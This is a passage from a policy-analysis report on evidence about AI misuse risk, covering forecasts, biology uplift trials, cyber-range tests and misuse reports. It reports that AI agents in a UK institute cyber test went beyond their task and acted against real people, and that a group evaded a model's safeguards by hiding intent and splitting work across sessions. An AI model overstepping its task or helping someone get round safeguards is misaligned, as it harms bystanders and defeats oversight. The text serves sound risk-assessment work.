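Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

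| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
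| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in 2024) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts of AI test scores were more optimistic than most but still far too low. Todd gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd assumed a rate between the old and the new. Second, Todd had misread low test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be close to a much bigger jump.

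Most of the six misses in the table have the same cause, that progress stayed fast, so they are not independent evidence. If progress had slowed in 2025, Todd might have written the opposite article. Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in one survey was 40% for FrontierMath in 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were fairly close on most of the other tests. Their one large error was on the test that matters most to an advisory body on security. They underestimated the result on Cybench, which measures hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

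The pattern predates current AI models. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Participants had underestimated progress on tests of AI but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Novices in the laboratory

In one biology trial, the experts expected too much of AI. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks that matter for making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

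| Forecasters (median) | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecast implied about 20 successes in the AI group, but there were about four. The novices without AI had roughly one more success, which is no real difference. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who have done something for 20 years forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups of forecasters were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

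Superforecasters did best here, although they had been the least accurate at predicting AI test results. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened before and to expect slow change. This makes their forecasts less accurate when a technology is improving quickly, but it works well when the question is whether beginners can learn a difficult manual skill in eight weeks. A panel that needs to judge both what a model can do and what people can do with it should probably include both kinds of forecaster, and should ask them about each question separately.

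After seeing the results and each other's answers, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved much closer together. They also cut their predictions for future trials, to a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Given the record on AI tests, these forecasts could easily turn out too low. The forecasters had also said that their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it. An advisory body could treat such a result as an indicator and agree in advance how to respond.

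### The June 2026 cyber warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. They wrote that they expected advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

News reports made the Five Eyes warning about AI sound worse than the original statement did. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, wrote that models able to launch attacks that "could overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses" were months away. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* described models outsmarting existing security knowledge. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) does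 not use the word "overwhelm", and its signatories also expected AI to help defenders. Anyone testing the warning has to test the statement and the news reports separately.

| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attack capability will change greatly within months (the agencies) | Came true in tests |
| AI makes attacks faster and easier for criminals (the agencies) | Largely borne out, though the agencies said it was already happening in June |
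| Defence will change greatly too (the agencies) | Partly true; AI finds many flaws, but people still have to fix them |
| AI will be able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses (news reports) | Not shown outside tests |

The best evidence for the first claim is the UK institute's December result, in which two OpenAI models beat its hardest simulated network less than six months after the warning. The test was run without safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do to a well-run bank. Attacks by people using AI agents rose markedly in the autumn, but Britain's NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in November.

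The agencies deserve some credit, but their task was easier than it looks because they were predicting that a change already under way would continue. The evidence was available by June, since Firefox's developers had fixed 423 security flaws in April alone with the help of a new model. The agencies' wording was also vague: "months" could mean two or eleven, and "fundamentally transforming" has no threshold. If they had given an 80% chance that a model would break through the institute's hardest network by 1 December, their forecast would now have a score of 0.04, and others could learn from it.

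Their advice was sensible given this uncertainty. They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and practise for a breach, and they admitted that none of this was new. Most organisations would benefit from these steps even if AI made no difference, so a false alarm would have done little harm. A vague warning can justify low-risk precautions like these, but it would be a poor basis for shutting down a service or restricting a technology.

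### Nine predictions about a first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors at the centre wrote two hypothetical scenarios and asked how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

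A prediction about the first major attack counts as a miss if the attack happens and contradicts it. Suppose someone predicts that the attackers will use a model anyone can download. The prediction fails if they use an ordinary account with an AI company instead, and remains unresolved if investigators never find out which model they used.

All nine predictions are about how an attack would happen, so years without one would not count against them. For the same reason, a government cannot use the pre-mortem to judge how likely an attack is. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports the pre-mortem team's warning that companies must act now, but justifying that urgency requires separate evidence of that likelihood. If an attack does happen, a single event will decide all nine predictions. Several might be right for the same reason, so seven correct out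 of nine could be less impressive than it looks.

People could also disagree about whether an attack counts. A group might use a chatbot to translate a manual it already owned, or kill ten people when the authors had thousands in mind. Someone should therefore define "major" and "AI-enabled" before an attack, and preferably choose a judge who did not write the predictions. The pre-mortem would then be more useful than most scenario work, because it is detailed enough to be proved wrong and companies can already check whether they are making the mistakes it describes.

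### Forecasts of harm

Even if experts expected AI's abilities years too late, the history of terrorism gives reasons to be careful about assuming that they also expect its harms too late. According to an account from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, letters containing anthrax, posted weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, and unconventional terrorism became a leading fear. In the 25 years since, terrorists have killed many people with guns, bombs and vehicles, but none has caused mass deaths with a biological weapon.

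This looks like a large overestimate, though that is hard to prove. Many of the fears had no probability or deadline attached, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Someone who put the chance of an attack at 2% a year would have had a 60% chance of seeing none in 25 years, and could reasonably feel vindicated. Governments also spent heavily on vaccines, laboratory security and intelligence, which may have stopped or deterred some attackers. Prevention rarely complicates forecasts of capability in this way. For example, no one was trying to stop AI from improving at mathematics.

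Still, the mistaken belief that Iraq had such weapons helped to justify a war. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) argues that dramatic warnings about technology in the late 1990s also distracted the United States from the growth of Islamist terrorism. The West Point account supports part of this, but it describes officials who were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq and discounted al-Qaeda because it had no state behind it. Excessive fear of technology may have contributed to the failure, but it was not the only cause.

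Terrorists' preferences help explain why the worst outcomes did not happen. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026, argues that terrorists have usually chosen tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) concludes that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

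People can overestimate the most frightening harms while underestimating more ordinary ones. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in combat and in daily operations. An expert who had watched only for biological weapons would have missed this.

Forecasters are also likely to overestimate the risk of a harm that requires many steps, because overestimates of each step's probability multiply. Suppose an attacker must complete four steps after getting help from an AI, and each has a 30% chance of success. The chance of completing all four is about 0.8%. A forecaster who has just read a vivid scenario and gives each step 50% will arrive at about 6%, nearly eight times too high. A novice with a chatbot still has to obtain materials, learn manual skills, avoid the police and release something that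 works. A cyberattack has fewer such steps because most of the work happens on a computer, and cyberattacks increased within months of the rise in capability.

So far, AI capabilities have tended to arrive earlier than forecast, particularly when the forecast looked more than a year ahead. Forecasts of harm have not been consistently wrong in one direction. Experts overestimated what novices could do with AI in a laboratory and probably overestimated biological terrorism after 2001, while most forecasters correctly expected no large effect of AI on employment or economic growth by now. If a panel predicts that a model will acquire a dangerous skill in 2030, a government would be wise to prepare for that to happen in 2027. But it should not automatically expect the first attack three years earlier as well, because the timing of an attack also depends on what attackers want and whether they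 can carry it out.

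## Experiments and tests: measuring a threat before it is used

Researchers can test some of what forecasters have to guess about what people will be able to do with AI. They have three main methods. In a demonstration, they show that something is possible. In a knowledge benchmark, they give a model a fixed set of questions and compare its score with that of human experts. In a controlled uplift trial, they give AI to one group, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Researchers can finish a demonstration in a day, while a large trial takes most of a year, so governments usually get the weaker evidence first.

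### Toxic molecules in six hours

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, holds conferences on new technologies that could affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. It asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak at one about how someone might misuse such tools. The company's scientists had hardly considered the question, so they tested their own software. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known warfare agents. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022.

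Nobody made any of the new molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted, and some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce. An attacker would still need a workable way to make one, ingredients that suppliers may refuse to sell, and a means of spreading the product. The specialists who built the software also ran it, so the experiment cannot show what a beginner could do. An attacker also does not need a new poison, since chemists have known very effective ones for decades. The finding matters more to inspectors who work from lists of named substances, because it suggests how quickly someone could find candidates that are not on any list.

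This worked well as an early assessment, though. A question from conference organisers led to a cheap test, and treaty specialists could discuss the result more than two years before the OPCW announced its AI group.

### An exam for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about solving problems that come up in virus experiments. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the experts answered questions from their own specialities. This figure is a ranking, so o3 could still have got many questions wrong.

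Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the score, because the person or model has to pick out every true statement from the four to ten given with each question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe this format in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used the same test. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask a colleague or an AI.

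A benchmark like this is useful for early warning because testers can repeat it cheaply on every new model, often on the day of release. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and had already chosen the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. After the virology result, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do, which remains an open question.

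### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site tried to answer this question with the trial whose results many forecasters got wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

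The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together represent the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group and five in the other group did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This range is so wide that the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or raising them from 6.6% to about 17%.

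The trial had little statistical power because very few participants succeeded. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant difference, which is a weaker result than finding that AI does not help.

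Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight, but its estimate fits the rest of the evidence better than no effect would.

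Even a participant who completed every task would have been a long way from making a weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants could not study at home or ask anybody for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A patient group with a skilled member would not face those restrictions.

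### Why the exam and the laboratory disagree

Weaker models probably do not explain the laboratory trial's result. Zhang and colleagues ran an uplift trial with 57 novices and many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. All the work was on a computer, and some problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. So similar models gave beginners a large advantage in answering biology questions but little or none in completing the laboratory work.

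The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means that people were failing to get the models' best answers or were overruling good ones. Something similar seems to have happened in the laboratory. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

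Many people concluded that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND offered another explanation after reading the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate.

A government should care which explanation is right. If lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, better chatbots will not change much until automated laboratories become common. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique and experience in judging cells by sight, yet far more novices managed it than the organisers had expected, and AI helped most with this task. Participants did much worse at a task that required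 exact choices on paper, where the models often made mistakes. This suggests that bad advice mattered a good deal, but it would take another trial to show whether novices with good advice would have succeeded.

### The missing trial

By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have published a completed laboratory trial with that year's models. The nearest equivalent is a small trial described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

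Reflection also compared its model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rather than with a search engine. This is a reasonable way to decide whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but it cannot measure the danger from AI as a whole. If both models gave a novice the same large amount of help, the comparison would show no difference.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift trials that have used human participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) These are some of those on biology:

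| Year | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Planning only | No significant difference |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to tell |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference |

The table shows no gain on paper in 2024 and a large one in 2026. The models improved greatly in between, which may explain the difference, but the trials also used different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. A new trial that did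 this would show whether better advice is getting novices past the stages where they used to stop.

The review also points out that uplift depends on the user. A lone beginner gains information but still lacks skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can divide the work and may put the same information to practical use. A state programme gains proportionally less because it already has experts, though a small improvement may matter more there. Almost all the large trials have studied beginners. They are easier to recruit than trained biologists and much easier than weapons scientists, but they are probably not the people most likely to succeed.

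### Simulated break-ins

Tests of cyberattacks are more realistic than biology trials. In a biology trial, a person has to act on the chatbot's advice, but a model can carry out a whole attack on a computer network itself. Testers only have to build a network and let the model attack it.

The UK's AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023. It uses 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch, along with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models' hacking skills, and its assessments of Chinese models include mathematics, software engineering and science. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

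In July 2026 the two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test used a range called The Last Ones, where models attempt a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, the best American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

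An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt can keep trying, and 22 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, somebody might notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a way in, so the result applies best to small companies with poor security. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

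Zero Energy is AISI's harder range, which two OpenAI models have beaten. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the December results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, and its medians were 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429 over its 11 completed runs. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

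The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so it would very likely succeed at least three times in four against this network. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one. The low cost is easier to generalise. When a skilled attack takes weeks of an expert's time, criminals save it for rich victims, but at a few hundred dollars an attempt they could afford to attack a small business such as a dental practice. They would first need a model this capable without its safeguards, which the testers had and the public does not.

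### How quickly the results age

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones only in April 2026. By May, a later version had completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI concluded that a company can change the estimate without releasing a new model, by training the old one further. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model on one date, and the product's name alone does not identify that version.

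Estimates of the trend have become outdated just as quickly. AISI measures the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models released since the February estimate had already exceeded the faster trend.

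A test also stops being informative once every strong model passes it, because nobody can tell from the results whether the next model is slightly better or far more dangerous. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". AISI spent five months building a test that the first two models of the new generation passed at once. Institutes will have to start work on the next range before a model has beaten the current one, and some of that work will be wasted if progress slows.

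Reassuring test results go out of date sooner than worrying ones. Later models will probably pass a test that an earlier model passed, so a positive result remains a useful warning, but a failure applies only to the model tested, with the tools and budget it had. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, for example, but OpenAI's next generation of models showed that AI could break into a well-defended network. The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the newest models could do. An advisory body that cites such a result should give the model and the date in the same sentence, and say when somebody will repeat the test.

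### From the test to the adviser

Constantin reports that AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later. AISI published its results on 1 December, and the NCSC issued its public advice the same day. The British government therefore had evidence before the launch, and the public got it about two weeks after. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before the date by which the developer planned to let anyone download the model. Defenders could do little in four days, but they knew roughly what to expect. Tests cannot happen much earlier than these did, because the model has to exist first.

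The route to the NCSC works because both organisations belong to one government and already build the ranges together. None of these experiments measures intent, because the models attack the ranges on a tester's instructions and the novices in Boston were paid volunteers. Advisers still need agencies such as the NCSC to assess intent.

Treaty boards and UN panels have no such route. They can read what the institutes publish or invite a speaker, as the OPCW's AI group did with outside experts, but they depend on the institutes to keep publishing, and CAISI has stopped. AISI is the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which should help its findings reach that report's writers. For the other bodies, a short briefing after each major test, with the technical details removed, would help. It would cost very little, and a chemist on the OPCW's Board could ask the testers directly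 whether a result mattered for chemistry.

Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and redesigned the tests. It was able to resume most of its work by the start of October. The changes are clearly right, but a model without free use of the internet is a less realistic attacker and may perform worse in tests than it would for a criminal.

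### Weapons that outsiders cannot test

Independent scientists can buy access to a chatbot and test it, but they can't do the same with an army's targeting system. The public literature on AI-enabled weapons therefore contains more advice on how to assess them than test results.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, a paper written for GC REAIM, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue that assessors should stop treating autonomous weapons as a class. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. Path planning, which helps a robot find its way, is generally uncontroversial, unlike using facial recognition to pick human targets. A decision support system could lead to many more civilian deaths and still fall outside rules written for autonomous weapons, because a person remains formally in charge. Conn and colleagues want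 assessors to list each capability in a system, judge its risks and examine how it interacts with the others.

One proposal is to create two kinds of database. A public, international one would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developer of each military system would keep a second, longer one, which would also list the system's components, the outside networks it depends on, and what people should watch for at every stage from design to deployment. For facial recognition, the questions for testers include whether the system can detect that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether it still works when people disguise themselves.

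Testing how a system's functions interact is the hardest part and probably the most valuable. Suppose a drone's navigation, target recognition and communications each work 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will work at once about 86% of the time. But smoke might block the view of the camera that both navigation and recognition rely on, while jamming cuts the link an operator would need to stop the attack. A tester who examined each function separately in good conditions would miss this.

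The proposal would give diplomats a shared vocabulary, which the talks on autonomous weapons lacked, but not much data. The public database would list mistaken identification as a risk without showing whether it happens once in 100 cases or once in 10,000, and Conn and colleagues expect the database for each system to stay confidential or secret. Armies understandably want this secrecy, because an enemy that learns a recognition system fails in fog or confuses two types of vehicle can wait for fog or paint its vehicles to cause that confusion. Manufacturers also have little to gain from publishing their failures, and a software update can make an accurate figure wrong within weeks.

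Governments could publish more about their weapons tests without revealing weak points to an enemy. They could state the conditions a system must be tested in, the error rate that would make them reject it, and whether someone other than the manufacturer ran the tests. An outside scientist could then judge whether the standard was reasonable, although not whether the system had met it. At present, outsiders learn how these weapons perform mainly after armies have used them, from strike records, leaks and wreckage.

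## Reports of actual misuse and battlefield use

Evidence of how people already use AI to do harm includes strike records, wreckage, AI companies' logs, interviews with former fighters and counts of cyberattacks. It arrives later than a forecast or a laboratory test, but often before the worst harm, so a government may still have time to act. It can also show that somebody wants to use a capability, which no test of a model can show.

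### A rocket programme in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and several versions of another missile. The group used Claude instead of human software engineers to write guidance software.

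Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. Its safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions, so no single conversation revealed their full intent.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but says it had only a limited view of the wider programme. It banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could still use the toolkit after the ban.

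Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's account. They have not seen the conversations, and they do not know who the group worked for or whether the rocket failed because of its software. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) repeats the story in *Using AI for Weapons Development* and predicts that more such cases will follow, but he adds no new evidence. Articles that only repeat Anthropic's account do not independently confirm it. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards partly failed does make the account more believable, because a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to volunteer this.

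The case is good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of uplift. The Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, was firing ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia years before chatbots could write software, though Anthropic does not link the group to the case. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that student rocket clubs build comparable control systems without AI. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models were much worse at such work a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Settling the matter would require knowing how long the same people would have taken without Claude.

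For early warning, the timing of the discovery matters more than how much AI helped the designers. Governments and UN panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes like this one from recovered hardware, often after someone has fired it. In this case, a company saw the work while the designers were still making mistakes.

Anthropic describes five other cases of weapons work, three in China and two in Russia. A small team of freelancers in Russia was building software for a drone swarm that could choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The team had tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work, which suggests that such users don't stand out much. A researcher in China was writing software to plan attacks on air defences and, partway through, changed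 the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

### What former Boko Haram members said

A company's logs contain the requests people made but rarely show what they did with the answers. Interviews can describe what people did, but they don't provide a record of the requests. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Juelich, who had worked on the group for almost a decade, said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that people agreed to talk only after a lot of trust-building.

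The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons, help design explosives and review missions. Both main factions had specialised units and internal training for this. In one episode, from a New York Times article excerpted by skybrian, a trench stopped fighters who were attacking a military base on motorcycles, and they asked AI for help before trying again.

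These interviews are good evidence that the group used AI in an organised way. Commanders and specialists were well placed to know, and Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gives an interviewer a chance to notice contradictions. The two factions are rivals, so a shared boast probably doesn't explain their similar accounts. But interviews with 27 people cannot show how many fighters used AI, and specialists probably used it more than most. Former fighters may also misremember or exaggerate their own importance, and even honest ones cannot know whether an attack would have failed without the chatbot.

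Juelich also cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The auditors did not carry out any of the plans, and the fighters could not prove what a chatbot had told them, but each source makes the other more credible.

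Juelich's study came out on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, at least 18 months after the interviewees had last been involved. Their accounts therefore concern models much weaker than today's. In May, the Combating Terrorism Center still described many feared uses of AI as hypothetical. The study shows that several of them no longer are, but it also fits the centre's view that terrorists prefer familiar methods, because the fighters mostly wanted help with guns, bombs and tactics they already knew.

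### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks should give a clearer picture because they are frequent enough to count. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the British rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, and on 24 November the agency called it "a marked rise". Attackers had combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The agency judged that this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

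Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief had described the rise as still to come. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that companies were fixing far more software flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements may be about different things, since the autumn attackers mostly used old weaknesses. If they are about the same thing, even a well-informed agency took about two months to recognise a change that began in September.

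According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data from 1 to 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September. The daily average rose from roughly six between April and August to about ten in September, then to about 52 in the first 16 days of October. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

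These reports cover all breaches, whether or not they involved AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but "many" could mean a third or nearly all. The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of attacks. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If each customer had reported a breach, one attack would have produced about 200 reports.

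On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, not a new kind of system. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that a presidential order prescribes the term. The FBI named no victims or culprits. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

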